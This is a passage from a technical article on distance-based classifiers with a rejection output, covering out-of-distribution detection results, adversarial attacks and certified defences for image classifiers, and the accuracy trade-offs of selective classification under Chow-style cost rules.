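| Energy of the ordinary logits | 80.3 | 77.2 | 82.0 | 79.3 | 84.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 66.3 | 77.5 | 63.6 | 77.2 | 87.9 |
| Mahalanobis, features of length 1 | 81.1 | 80.9 | 82.5 | 84.1 | 89.3 |
| Distance to nearby training images | 81.5 | 80.8 | 73.0 | 44.8 | 83.6 |
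| CORE | 82.1 | 80.8 | 86.7 | 84.3 | 90.7 |

The plain Mahalanobis distance ranged from 63.6% to 87.9%, while the energy score stayed between 77% and 84%. But rescaling the feature vectors to length 1 before computing the distance made it better than the energy score on all five networks. So losing the length information, as an angle test does, seems to matter less here than the noise that length adds.

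Measuring the distance to nearby training images did worse than guessing on ViT, partly because Yang, Kim and Bahk gave every method only about 13 ImageNet images per class to compare with. With the full training set, its result rose from 44.8% to 77.8%, while that of the rescaled Mahalanobis distance hardly changed (84.1% to 84.8%).

CORE combines the two kinds of information. It removes the part of the feature vector that points along the predicted class's weight vector, then compares the direction of the remainder with that of the average remainder for the class. It puts the result and the energy on the same scale and adds them. The energy and the remainder often fail on different inputs, so the sum works better than either alone.

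For two of the networks, Yang, Kim and Bahk report each OOD dataset separately. Averaging their figures gives the following near and far results:

| AUROC (%) | R18, near | R18, far | Swin, near | Swin, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 79.8 | 80.5 | 82.1 | 85.2 |
| Mahalanobis, features of length 1 | 73.2 | 83.8 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| CORE | 78.4 | 83.3 | 88.9 | 91.9 |

On the small convolutional network, the distance was better for far inputs and much worse for near ones. On Swin it was better for both, so neither network's result for near OOD inputs holds for all networks. None of these networks was trained with a slot, so the results concern distances computed after training.

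### Large pre-trained models and language

With features from large pre-trained networks, distances have a bigger advantage over softmax. *Multi-layer Radial Basis Function Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2025) compares scores on the fixed features of DINOv2 and of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. For ImageNet's thousand classes, the AUROCs were:

| AUROC (%) | DINOv2, near | DINOv2, far | CLIP, near | CLIP, far |
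|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 67.8 | 73.0 | 65.0 | 69.8 |
| Distance to nearby training images | 77.5 | 94.7 | 57.8 | 61.1 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 83.8 | 96.3 | 78.2 | 91.5 |
| Layers of learned centres | 78.8 | 92.6 | 72.0 | 88.5 |

The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to one broad Gaussian fitted to all the training data, which is similar to Linderman and colleagues' Gaussian background. It scored highest in every column. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and DINOv2 features, it reached 95.2% even for near inputs, whereas small networks trained from scratch typically reach about 80%. This success may be limited to everyday objects like those common in DINOv2's training data. On the specialised datasets of Yang, Kar and colleagues, a Mahalanobis distance on DINOv2's original features separated new classes from known ones with an AUROC of only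 62.3%.

The softmax baseline is probably weaker than it needs to be. Its FPR95 was exactly 100% in most of the tests, which would happen if so many confidences rounded to 1 that no threshold could separate them. But another score computed from the softmax probabilities still had FPR95s of 70.2% and 75.2% on DINOv2's features, so most of the gap remains.

The "layers of learned centres" in the table are the paper's own method, a multi-layer radial basis function network. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was about 2 to 3 points below that of an ordinary output layer. A further experiment on CIFAR-10 added one to four trainable layers on top of CLIP's fixed features. Adding ordinary layers made OOD detection worse, while adding layers of centres made it slightly better. The paper suggests that the ordinary layers may quickly collapse the features again. However, the OOD score for those layers was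 softmax confidence, so growing overconfidence could have caused the same decline without any collapse.

There is less evidence on language. Zhang, Das and Kumar trained BERT, a 2018 language model, to sort sentences into 150 kinds of request, then tested it on 1,500 sentences that asked for something else. The AUROC was 0.897 for softmax, 0.917 for DUQ, 0.964 for an ensemble and 0.969 for both SNGP and their own method. DUQ was less well calibrated than softmax, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.059 compared with 0.024. BERT is much smaller than current language models, and they leave larger models to future work.

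## Whether the slot stops adversarial inputs

An unfamiliar input can land near a class centre by accident, as the zebra did in the earlier example, but an attacker can also try to put one there. An adversarial input is one that somebody has changed slightly, often too little for a person to notice, to make a classifier get it wrong. Some researchers have hoped that distance-based outputs would resist such changes, because they expected the changed input to end up in an empty part of the feature space, where the slot has the highest probability.

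### The local-response hypothesis

The idea goes back to Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, who argued that neural networks are easy to fool because they behave too much like linear functions. Suppose a logit is $w\cdot x$, and an attacker changes each of $n$ pixels by a small amount $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The logit then rises by

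$$\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|=\varepsilon\,m\,n$$

where $m$ is the average size of the weights. With 784 pixels, an average weight of 0.1 and a change of 0.1 per pixel, the logit rises by 7.8, although no single pixel has changed much.

If a unit responds only near a centre, its output falls in every direction away from that centre, so an attack should leave the network with low confidence in every class. To test this on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues changed each pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that raised the loss. They also fed random noise to the networks and counted any class probability above 0.5 as an error.

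| Network | Errors on attacked digits | Average confidence when wrong | Errors on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier with softmax | 99.9% | 79.3% | 59.8% |
| Deeper network with softmax | 89.4% | 97.6% | 98.4% |
| Radial basis function network | 55.4% | 1.2% | 0% |

The radial basis function network still misclassified more than half of the adversarial digits. But its average confidence in these wrong answers was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary test digits, so a confidence threshold could have rejected nearly all of them.

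This network measured distances directly on the pixels, with no layers in between, and Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that such units generalise poorly. They also tried deep versions, but every model curved enough to resist the attack fitted its training data badly. They mention a constant extra output as the traditional remedy for meaningless inputs, but did not test one.

### Why an attacker can aim for a centre

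The hypothesis assumes that an attack leaves the features far from every centre. The attack in this experiment took one step that raised the loss and did not search for a wrong class that the network would accept. An attacker who knows the centres can do that search by using the gradients of the distances, which training already relies on, to change the pixels and bring the features closer to a chosen centre. If the features end up within $\sqrt\lambda$ of a wrong centre and farther from all the others, the classifier gives a wrong answer with a low $p_0$.

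The slot makes adversarial attacks somewhat harder. Suppose a feature vector lies on its own centre and the attacker moves it straight toward another centre $D$ units away. Without a slot, the answer changes at the midpoint, after $D/2$. With a slot, the attacker must reach the circle of radius $\sqrt\lambda$ around the other centre, after $D-\sqrt\lambda$. For $\lambda=4$ and centres 4 units apart, both distances are 2, so the slot adds nothing. For centres 6 units apart, the distance is 3 without the slot and 4 with it. However far apart the centres are, the slot less than doubles the distance the features must travel.

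Whether the slot stops an adversarial input then depends on how far a small change to the pixels can move the features. If a network compares pixels directly, changing 784 of them by up to 0.25 each moves the input at most $0.25\times\sqrt{784}=7$ units. A deep network can turn the same change into a much larger move through feature space, and the slot's loss has no term that directly limits this.

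A network can resist random inputs and still be vulnerable to adversarial ones. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network until it made no errors on random noise, but they could still fool it by taking a single gradient step from a noise image.

Attackers may also try to make an unfamiliar input look familiar, so that the classifier assigns it to a class instead of rejecting it. Or they may try to push a familiar input outside all the circles, so that the classifier wrongly rejects it. This second attack is possible only because the classifier can reject inputs.

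### A margin loss with a rejection threshold

Habib Zadeh and colleagues took up the hypothesis in 2018 and managed to train deep networks with distance-based outputs. Besides the loss from LeNet-5, they used a margin loss:

$$d_y+\sum_{j\ne y}\max(0,\lambda-d_j)$$

The correct centre pulls the example with a force of 1 at any distance, whereas the slot's pull fades near the centre. Each wrong centre pushes the example away with a force of 1 until the two are at least $\lambda$ apart. After training, the classifier rejects any input whose distance to the nearest centre exceeds a threshold.

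The best version reduced the features to two numbers for each class and used the sum of their absolute values as the distance. It classified 99.22% of handwritten test digits correctly, against 99.06% for an ordinary network with the same layers below the output. The difference of 16 digits in 10,000 could easily be chance, and the distance formula was the best of eight on the same test set. With the LeNet-5 loss and the same distance, accuracy was 98.93%, and with plain squared distances it was 97.18%.

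For the attacks, Habib Zadeh and colleagues set the rejection threshold so that accuracy fell to 98% or 95%, counting rejected digits as errors. They attacked the first 100 test digits with standard software at its default settings, trying to make the network classify each digit as each of the nine others. An attack succeeded only if the network accepted the altered image as the intended wrong digit. The table shows results for an iterative attack, which changes the image in many small steps. Distortion is the root-mean-square change per pixel, averaged over successful attacks.

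| Network | Successes out of 9 | Distortion | Successes, trained with noise | Distortion, trained with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin loss, 98% accuracy | 3.93 | 0.175 | 0.76 | 0.213 |
| Margin loss, 95% accuracy | 1.09 | 0.178 | 0.03 | 0.230 |
| LeNet-5 loss, 98% accuracy | 2.15 | 0.127 | 1.10 | 0.149 |
| LeNet-5 loss, 95% accuracy | 1.40 | 0.121 | 0.64 | 0.159 |
| Ordinary network | 1.03 | 0.050 | 1.16 | 0.102 |

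For networks trained without noise, this table doesn't support the paper's claim that its method is "very resistant to various adversarial attacks". At 98% accuracy, the iterative attack succeeded almost four times as often against the margin loss as against the ordinary network, and at 95% about equally often. Successful attacks on the margin loss needed much larger distortions, though, which matters if an attacker has to avoid being noticed. The margin loss did better against a one-step attack, which succeeded on average on 0.79 of nine targets at 98% accuracy and 0.36 at 95%, compared with 1.8 for the ordinary network.

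Adding random noise to the training images greatly improved the margin-loss network's resistance to the iterative attack, which then almost never succeeded at 95% accuracy. The noise slightly worsened the ordinary network's result. This is the paper's strongest evidence for classifying by distance with a rejection option, although the benefit depends on the noise as well as the distances.

But the attacks were probably too weak to measure resistance. The undefended network withstood eight of nine attempts per image, which suggests a poor search for adversarial inputs. Habib Zadeh and colleagues also ran a stronger attack, L-BFGS, which often succeeded. Against the network trained with the margin loss and no noise, it needed an average distortion of only 0.072 at 98% accuracy and 0.063 at 95%, less than half of what the iterative attack used. The ordinary network required 0.049. Under L-BFGS,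 then, distances and rejection raised the required distortion by about 30% to 50%, instead of more than tripling it.

Even these averages are rough. The two margin-loss figures come from one network with two thresholds, and the average distortion is lower for the stricter threshold. An ideal attack couldn't need less distortion to get past a stricter threshold, so either the averages cover different sets of successful attacks or the attack did not always find the smallest change.

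The confidence figures also suggest that attacks can move an input close to a wrong centre. In the margin-loss network at 98% accuracy, average confidence was 207 times higher for clean digits than for digits on which the iterative attack succeeded. Confidence in this network shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-d}$, and a factor of 207 corresponds to about 5 units of distance. At least one attacked digit must therefore have landed almost as close to a wrong centre as clean digits typically are to their own, although training was meant to keep wrong centres 550 units away.

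The L-BFGS attack could also start from random noise. On average, a distortion of 0.040 was enough to make the margin-loss network accept a noise image as a chosen digit, compared with 0.019 for the ordinary network. When training included noise, the averages were 0.089 for the margin-loss network and 0.010 for the ordinary one. Habib Zadeh and colleagues argue, based on a small number of pictures, that the altered images for the margin-loss network begin to resemble the chosen digit and that some might fool a person.

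An attacker without access to the network does worse. Habib Zadeh and colleagues tested the margin-loss network on digits that had fooled the ordinary network under the one-step attack. Of these, 23.8% also fooled the margin-loss network when its accuracy was 98%, and 10.5% did when its accuracy was 95%. Adversarial inputs from the iterative attack on the ordinary network never fooled it, but it rejected only 4% to 6% of them because their distortions were mostly too small to affect it.

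### Rejecting on the evidence of several layers

*Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples* (Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues, 2019) runs a better test, using an attack designed against the rejection rule itself. The detector trains a separate classifier on the features from each of three layers. Each classifier works like a radial basis function network, so its class scores drop in regions without training data. A fourth classifier of the same kind combines the results. The system rejects an input if the highest class score does not exceed a constant $\theta$, which amounts to adding a "none of the above" output with the fixed score $\theta$.

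The attack lowers the correct class's score and raises that of the highest-scoring wrong class. It ignores the reject output, so its objective does not reward moving an input into the rejection region. Sotgiu and colleagues ran it on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, with five random splits of 10,000 training and 1,000 test images. They set $\theta$ so that the detector rejected 10% of unattacked images. They counted a rejection as correct under attack but as an error otherwise.

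Small changes to the images increased the rejection rate, as the hypothesis predicts, because the features moved away from the training classes. With larger changes, the attacked images became indistinguishable from ordinary training examples in feature space, and the detector failed. Both the three-layer detector and an earlier version that used only the last layer did better under attack than an undefended network. The three-layer version was only slightly better than the earlier one. For some sizes of attack on CIFAR-10, it rejected fewer images but classified the ones it accepted correctly more often.

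The paper also gives a way to check an evaluation of a defence. Every defence must fail if the attacker can change the input enough, since the attacker could then turn one digit into another. If accuracy doesn't fall to zero under very large changes, the attack has probably missed some adversarial inputs.

Papernot and Frosst's *How to know when machine learning does not know* describes a similar check at every layer of the network. The method compares an input's features with those of the nearest training examples, and assigns low "credibility" if the examples' labels disagree with the network's answer. In a test on traffic sign images altered by attacks that weren't designed to evade this check, most images got high softmax confidence but low credibility.

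An attacker who knows about the check can alter an input so that the first hidden layer's output resembles that of an example from the wrong class. The outputs of later layers then tend to match that class too. When pictures of house numbers were attacked this way, the method assigned every image to the attacker's chosen class. But many of the images had become ambiguous to a person, so checking several layers may at least force an attacker to make more visible changes.

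### A model car that stops when it rejects

In *Deep-RBF Networks for Anomaly Detection in Automotive Cyber-Physical Systems*, Burruss, Ramakrishna and Dubey (2021) tried a distance-based output on a small self-driving car. They divided the steering angle into ten classes of 6 degrees each and gave NVIDIA's steering network, DAVE-II, one learned centre for each class. They trained it with a smooth version of the margin loss. The car stopped if the extra output exceeded 0.6.

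As an attack, they laid black lines across the track to confuse the steering. Each network drove toward the lines 12 times.

| Result | Distances with rejection | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Left the lane | 2 | 8 |
| Completed the track | 3 | 4 |
| Stopped safely | 7 | not possible |

The car left its lane less often with the distance-based network, mainly because it stopped. The ordinary network had no threshold for stopping the car, so the experiment does not show how much the distances contributed. On 1,028 images from the runs, 96.4% of the distance-based network's alarms were genuine, and it caught 90.8% of the attacked images. For a separate detector that works by reconstructing the image, the figures were 88.5% and 90%. The distance-based network took 44 milliseconds per image to steer and detect attacks, while the ordinary network and the separate detector together took 118.

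Burruss and colleagues also tested an attack on training data. They added a yellow note to pictures of traffic signs and relabelled them as 80 km/h limit signs, so that the network would learn to misread any sign with such a note. With 5% of the training data altered, the attack succeeded more than 30% of the time against an ordinary network. Reaching a similar success rate against the distance-based network required altering about 53% of the data, and by 70% the attack had defeated both networks.

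These results are encouraging for unusual markings and mislabelled data, but neither attack was designed to evade the detector. For example, the lines on the track weren't chosen to bring the features closer to a wrong steering centre.

### Attacks designed against detectors in 2025 and 2026

More recent tests show how quickly detection can fail when an attacker targets it. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, attacked several detection scores from ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. One attack made unfamiliar images look familiar to the detector by changing each pixel value by at most 2, 4 or 8 on the 0–255 scale. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over six OOD datasets.

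| Score | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 57.8% | 25.1% | 3.8% |
| Energy | 55.2% | 22.9% | 3.2% |
| Distance to class boundaries | 69.5% | 43.5% | 17.9% |
| Energy, smoothed | 80.6% | 70.0% | 51.2% |
| Distance to class boundaries, smoothed | 81.0% | 74.6% | 58.8% |

At 8 steps, the energy score ranked an attacked OOD image as more familiar than a real familiar one in about 97% of pairs. This result is relevant to the slot because the slot ranks inputs exactly as the energy of the same logits does. However, these logits came from an ordinary output layer, and a network trained with a slot might be easier or harder to attack.

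ROSS, the paper's own method, produces the smoothed scores. It adds random noise to 25 copies of the image and takes their median score, with a bonus if the image already looks familiar and the score is stable. This helps a lot against small changes, but at 8 steps the result is close to guessing.

Smoothing also costs accuracy on unattacked images. For a score based on the spread of the softmax probabilities, Stoica and colleagues measured the following:

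| Amount of noise | AUROC without attack | AUROC under attack, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2% | 18.9% |
| 0.05 | 89.6% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 84.7% | 54.3% |
| 0.25 | 58.8% | 50.5% |

Most of these attacks targeted the original score instead of the smoothed one. In a short extra test with changes of up to 4 steps, Stoica and colleagues attacked the smoothed score directly, and the AUROC was about 3 points higher than under the ordinary attack. They attribute this to noisy gradients. It may also mean that a better attack on the smoothed score has yet to be found, so the robustness has been observed only against particular attacks and is not guaranteed.

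*TriScore* (2026) concludes that its own detector, which combines the energy with two other checks, is not robust to an attack that aims to fool both the classifier and the detector. Its main measure is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong and the detector fails to flag, when the detector raises false alarms on 5% of familiar images. When the attack targeted only the classifier, this share was between 16% and 77%, depending on the network. When the attack also aimed to avoid detection, the share was between 86% and 99%. The network with the lowest share under the first attack, 16%, had the highest under the second, 99%. The images from the second attack also got past the energy score and softmax confidence at least 99% of the time, though the attack hadn't targeted either.

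Adversarial training, which repeatedly attacks the network during training and teaches it the right response, does better. In *RODEO* (2025), a detector trained with outliers had an AUROC of 93.1% on CIFAR-10 without an attack and 0.0% under a long iterative one. With adversarial training, it had 87.4% and 70.2%. But on a dataset of industrial defects, the adversarially trained detector's AUROC was only 61.5% without an attack and 14.9% with one.

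An example in *HALO* (2025) suggests that training must include attacks on outliers as well as on familiar data. The example has two classes in a plane and outliers in two of the corners, arranged so that a classifier could in principle resist every allowed attack on both its classification and its outlier detection. For a slot, this would mean training it to keep $p_0$ low on attacked familiar inputs and high on attacked outliers.

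*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) averages its results over six conditions, one without an attack and five with different attacks. This is broader than testing a single attack, but a real attacker would choose whichever one worked best, so the average may overstate how well the defense would hold up.

### What a certificate can guarantee

An AUROC measured under attack is an upper limit on the worst case, because a better attack might lower it further. A certificate gives a lower limit on the detector's performance that holds against any attack of a stated size. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) reports both limits and obtains its certificates without specially training the classifier.

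*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) instead trains the network to make certification possible. The method lets each pixel vary within a range and calculates the resulting range of each layer's output. This gives the highest confidence that any allowed change to an OOD image could produce, and training lowers that maximum. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) combines an ordinary classifier with a separate certified detector that distinguishes familiar inputs from outliers.

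These two guarantees limit the confidence around unfamiliar images, but they don't prevent an attacker from changing a familiar image of one class so that it is accepted as another. At least in 2022, providing such guarantees also meant weaker resistance to attacks in practice. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) concluded that certified detectors could not compete with adversarially trained ones when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 steps.

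A distance-based slot permits a simple certificate of its own. If the network stretches the distance between two inputs by at most a factor $L$, an attack of length $\varepsilon$ moves the feature vector by at most $L\varepsilon$. An input whose features lie $r$ units from the nearest centre therefore stays rejected under the highest-output rule as long as

$$r-L\varepsilon>\sqrt\lambda$$

Keeping $L$ small is difficult. In a network of ten residual blocks that each stretch distances by at most a factor of 1.5, $L$ could be as large as $1.5^{10}\approx58$. With $\lambda=4$ and an input 5 units from the nearest centre, the certificate then covers attacks up to a length of 0.052. An attack of that length, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image, changes each number by about a quarter of one brightness step.

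## What rejection costs in accuracy

Rejecting an input helps only if the classifier would have answered it wrongly. Rejecting an input it would have classified correctly discards a right answer and means a person has to look at the input instead. When unfamiliar inputs are rare, a "none of the above" output that catches most of them may still not be worth using, because most of the inputs it rejects will be familiar.

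### Coverage and the risk–coverage curve

In selective classification, a classifier answers some inputs and rejects the rest. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers. Accuracy on answered inputs is the share of those answers that are correct, and risk is 1 minus that accuracy. Any answer to an out-of-distribution (OOD) input counts as wrong, because the right class isn't among those the classifier can choose.

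A risk–coverage curve shows how the risk changes as the threshold moves. Accepting the inputs one at a time, from least to most uncertain, gives the points on the curve. If a classifier's answers to five inputs, in that order, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong, the risk is 0 at coverages of 20% and 40%, then 0.33 at 60%, 0.25 at 80% and 0.40 at full coverage. Many papers summarise the curve by the average of these risks (the area under the curve), which is 0.20 here, and a lower average is better.

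This average reacts strongly to a single confident mistake. If the wrong answer in third place moves up to first, the average rises from 0.20 to 0.50, although the classifier still makes the same two mistakes. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) therefore proposes counting wrong answers as a share of all inputs, including the rejected ones. By that measure the same change raises the average only from 0.16 to 0.24. For a classifier with accuracy $a$, the new area is

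$$(1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a)+\tfrac12(1-a)^2$$

where the AUROC measures how well the score separates wrong answers from right ones. At 80% accuracy the area is 0.10 for a random score, 0.036 for an AUROC of 0.9 and 0.02 for a perfect ranking.

Rejection can also improve accuracy only up to a limit, which Rabanser and Papernot (2025) use as their benchmark in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* The best a classifier can do is reject only its own mistakes. If it gets a share $a$ of all inputs right before any rejection and answers a share $c$ of them, its accuracy on answered inputs is at most $a/c$, or 100% if $c$ is below $a$. With $a$ = 80% and $c$ = 90%, the limit is 88.9%.

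Real classifiers fall short of the limit for several reasons, including noisy labels and a score that misranks inputs. Rabanser and Papernot find that recalibrating the probabilities does little to close the gap, because it rarely changes the ranking. Changing $\lambda$ after training also does little, because it only moves the classifier along its curve.

### Chow's rule

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rejection rule for a classifier whose inputs all belong to known classes. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and a rejection costs $c$. If $P(k\mid x)$ is the true probability that input $x$ belongs to class $k$, the best answer is the most probable class, and it is wrong with probability $1-\max_k P(k\mid x)$. That is also the expected cost of answering. The cheaper option is therefore to reject when

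$$1-\max_k P(k\mid x)>c$$

The total cost is a sum over inputs, and the decision on one input doesn't affect the others, so choosing the cheaper option for each input minimises the total. If a wrong answer costs 500 euros and a manual check costs 50, then $c=0.1$ and the classifier should answer only when its best answer is at least 90% likely to be correct. If the check costs 300 euros, then $c=0.6$ and a two-class classifier should never reject, because its best answer is at most 50% likely to be wrong.

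The familiar threshold on softmax confidence is Chow's rule with the network's probabilities in place of the true ones.

### The second term for unfamiliar inputs

Chow's rule has no place for an input that belongs to no class. To add one, let $p_0$ be the true probability that the input is OOD and $p_k$ the probability that it belongs to class $k$, so that they all add up to 1. Let a wrong answer cost 1 on a familiar input and $b$ on an OOD input. The classifier should then reject when

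$$(1-p_0-\max_k p_k)+b\,p_0>c$$

The bracketed term is the probability that the input is familiar but the answer is wrong. The other term is the expected penalty for answering an OOD input.

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad ($b=1$), the two terms merge and the rule becomes $1-\max_k p_k>c$. The highest class probability of a classifier with a "none of the above" slot is then exactly the right score. It doesn't separate ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones, but this does no harm here because the classifier should reject both.

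The order in which to reject inputs can change when some errors carry a larger penalty than others. The ambiguous stroke described earlier has $p_0=0.02$ and a top class probability of 0.49, while the OOD image has $p_0=0.40$ and a top class probability of 0.60. If every error has a penalty of 1, the expected penalty for answering is 0.51 for the stroke and 0.40 for the image, so the classifier should reject the stroke first. If the penalty for answering an OOD input is five times the penalty for misclassifying a familiar one, the expected penalties are 0.59 and 2.0, so the classifier should reject the image first.

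Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive the corresponding rule when rejecting an OOD input costs nothing. Let $c_{\text{in}}$ be the cost of rejecting a familiar input, $c_{\text{out}}$ the cost of answering an OOD one and $1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}}$ the cost of misreading a familiar one. The best rule rejects when

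$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\Big(1-\max_k P(k\mid x)\Big)+c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{p_{\text{OOD}}(x)}{p_{\text{familiar}}(x)}>c_{\text{in}}$$

where $P(k\mid x)$ now assumes that the input is familiar. With $c_{\text{out}}=0$ this is Chow's rule. If misreading a familiar input costs nothing, only the density ratio remains, which is what the slot tries to estimate.

Softmax confidence contains no information about the density ratio, and it can even rank inputs in the wrong order. Suppose one photograph shows a cat with probability 0.45, a dog with probability 0.05 and an unknown animal with probability 0.50. For another, the probabilities are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. An ordinary softmax leaves out the unknown animal and rescales the other two probabilities to sum to 1, so its confidence is 0.9 for the first photograph and 0.5 for the second. A confidence threshold therefore rejects the second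 photograph before the first, even though the first is five times as likely to show an unknown animal.

Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, derive the same kind of rule but require the classifier to accept at least a given share of familiar inputs. The best score is again the risk of misclassification plus a constant times the density ratio. They conclude that existing single-score methods are not optimal for this task. This includes using a slot's $p_0$ alone, which leaves out doubt between the known classes.

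### An example with 10,000 inputs

The effect of a threshold on accuracy depends heavily on how many inputs are OOD. Suppose a classifier receives 10,000 inputs, of which 200 are OOD, and gets 80% of the familiar ones right. Its threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs and 25.9% of OOD inputs, which is the average FPR95 for PreLoad on CIFAR-100.

Without rejection, the classifier classifies 7,840 inputs correctly, an accuracy of 78.4%. With the threshold, it rejects 490 of the 9,800 familiar inputs and 148 of the 200 OOD inputs, 638 in all. It catches about three quarters of the OOD inputs, but only 23% of the inputs it rejects are OOD. It still assigns a class to the other 52 OOD inputs, and those answers are bound to be wrong.

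The effect on accuracy depends on which familiar inputs the classifier rejects. If it would have got only half of those 490 right, rejecting them loses 245 correct answers, and accuracy on the 9,362 answered inputs is 81.1%. If they were as easy as the other familiar inputs, rejecting them loses 392 correct answers, and accuracy is 79.6%. Rabanser and Papernot's limit for this coverage is 83.7%, which the classifier would reach if all 638 rejected inputs were ones it would have got wrong.

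The same threshold looks very different when no inputs are OOD or when 20% are:

| Out of 10,000 inputs | No OOD inputs | 2% OOD | 20% OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs rejected | 500 | 638 | 1,882 |
| OOD inputs among them | 0 | 148 (23%) | 1,482 (79%) |
| OOD inputs answered | 0 | 52 | 518 |
| Accuracy without rejection | 80.0% | 78.4% | 64.0% |
| Accuracy on answered inputs, if rejected familiar ones were 50% accurate | 81.6% | 81.1% | 76.4% |
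| Accuracy on answered inputs, if rejected familiar ones were 80% accurate | 80.0% | 79.6% | 74.9% |

When 20% of inputs are unfamiliar, rejection raises accuracy by 11 to 12 points, and the gain depends little on which familiar inputs the classifier also rejects. When only 2% are unfamiliar, the gain is between 1 and 3 points. At the high end of that range, more than half of the gain comes from rejecting familiar inputs that the classifier would probably have misclassified.

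If all mistakes are equally harmful, rejection is worthwhile when it does less harm than a mistake multiplied by the share of rejected inputs that the classifier would have got wrong. With 2% OOD inputs, that share is 62% if the rejected familiar inputs were hard and 39% if they were ordinary. With 20% OOD inputs, the shares are 89% and 83%, respectively.

FPR95 varies widely between kinds of OOD input. The same network's FPR95 rose from 25.9% to 80.5% on the near-OOD images from CIFAR-10. If all 200 OOD inputs were of that kind, the classifier would reject 39 of them, along with 490 familiar inputs. Accuracy would then rise only from 78.4% to 78.6%, assuming the rejected familiar inputs would have been classified correctly as often as the other familiar inputs.

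### Why a better OOD detector can make answers worse

In *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) studied the case where a classifier receives both familiar and OOD inputs and the user wants only correct answers. The score should then separate the familiar inputs that are classified correctly from both the misclassified familiar inputs and the OOD inputs.

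A detector can get better at spotting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs while catching fewer of the classifier's mistakes on familiar ones. If it assigns lower uncertainty to familiar inputs that the classifier gets wrong, its OOD AUROC rises, because an OOD test counts those inputs as familiar. But more of them then get past the threshold.

Xia and Bouganis trained a 50-layer network five times on 200 ImageNet classes, and its error rate was 19%. They tested it on nine out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets, which ranged from similar ImageNet classes to bowel tissue and random noise. The table gives the share of images wrongly accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of correctly classified familiar images. The usual FPR95 sets the threshold using all familiar images, not just those classified correctly.

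| Score | Misread familiar images | OOD images, average | Similar ImageNet classes (near) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 52.1% | 43.3% | 59.7% |
| Softmax entropy | 54.1% | 38.2% | 58.5% |
| Energy | 69.8% | 35.3% | 68.7% |
| SIRC, entropy with residual | 54.0% | 30.1% | 58.9% |

The energy score caught more OOD images than softmax confidence did, but it let through 70% of the network's mistakes, compared with 52% for softmax confidence. The slot ranks inputs in the same order as the energy score, so a threshold on $p_0$ alone may well have the same weakness, although the networks tested had ordinary output layers.

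SIRC (Softmax Information Retaining Combination) is the method that Xia and Bouganis propose. It combines a softmax score $S_1$ with a score $S_2$ that says something about unfamiliarity. Both are higher for more trustworthy inputs, and the combined score is

$$-(S_1^{\max}-S_1)\big(1+e^{-b(S_2-a)}\big)$$

where $S_1^{\max}$ is the highest value that $S_1$ can take. The first bracket is the softmax doubt, and the second multiplies it when $S_2$ is unusually low. Xia and Bouganis set $a$ three standard deviations below the average $S_2$ of familiar data and $b$ to 1 divided by the standard deviation, so they need no OOD data.

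With these settings, the multiplier is 1.05 when an input's $S_2$ is average, 2 when it is three standard deviations below average, and 21 when it is six below. If softmax confidence is 0.95, the multiplier raises the doubt from 0.05 to 0.052, 0.10 or 1.05 respectively. Familiar inputs rarely have an $S_2$ that low, so their ranking by doubt hardly changes, and SIRC keeps most of softmax's ability to find mistakes.

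In the table, $S_2$ is the negative of the "residual", the length of the part of the feature vector outside the main directions in which familiar features vary. Used alone, it detected the network's mistakes no better than guessing. Xia and Bouganis say other scores can replace it. The negative of a soft minimum distance is a natural candidate, although distances may also carry some information about mistakes.

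Plain softmax confidence did best when misclassified familiar images accounted for nearly all of the total penalty, and the other scores overtook it as OOD images became more common or were penalised more heavily. Users can choose the penalties, but Xia and Bouganis point out that users usually know very little about the share of OOD inputs.

### Adding the scores or multiplying them

The optimal rule of Narasimhan and colleagues adds its two terms, while SIRC multiplies them, so SIRC can't be optimal in general. The product can miss unfamiliar inputs when softmax is very confident. If softmax confidence is 0.9999, the multiplier must reach 100 to raise the doubt from 0.0001 to 0.01, which requires an $S_2$ more than seven standard deviations below the average. With a sum, a large enough density ratio leads to rejection however confident softmax is.

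Narasimhan and colleagues tested their sum with the same residual score on an ImageNet classifier. Half of the test images were OOD, and answering one of them cost three times as much as misreading a familiar image. Each figure is the area under the resulting risk–coverage curve, so lower is better:

| OOD images | Softmax confidence | SIRC, residual | Sum, residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.241 | 0.178 | 0.145 |
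| Bowel tissue | 0.218 | 0.161 | 0.149 |
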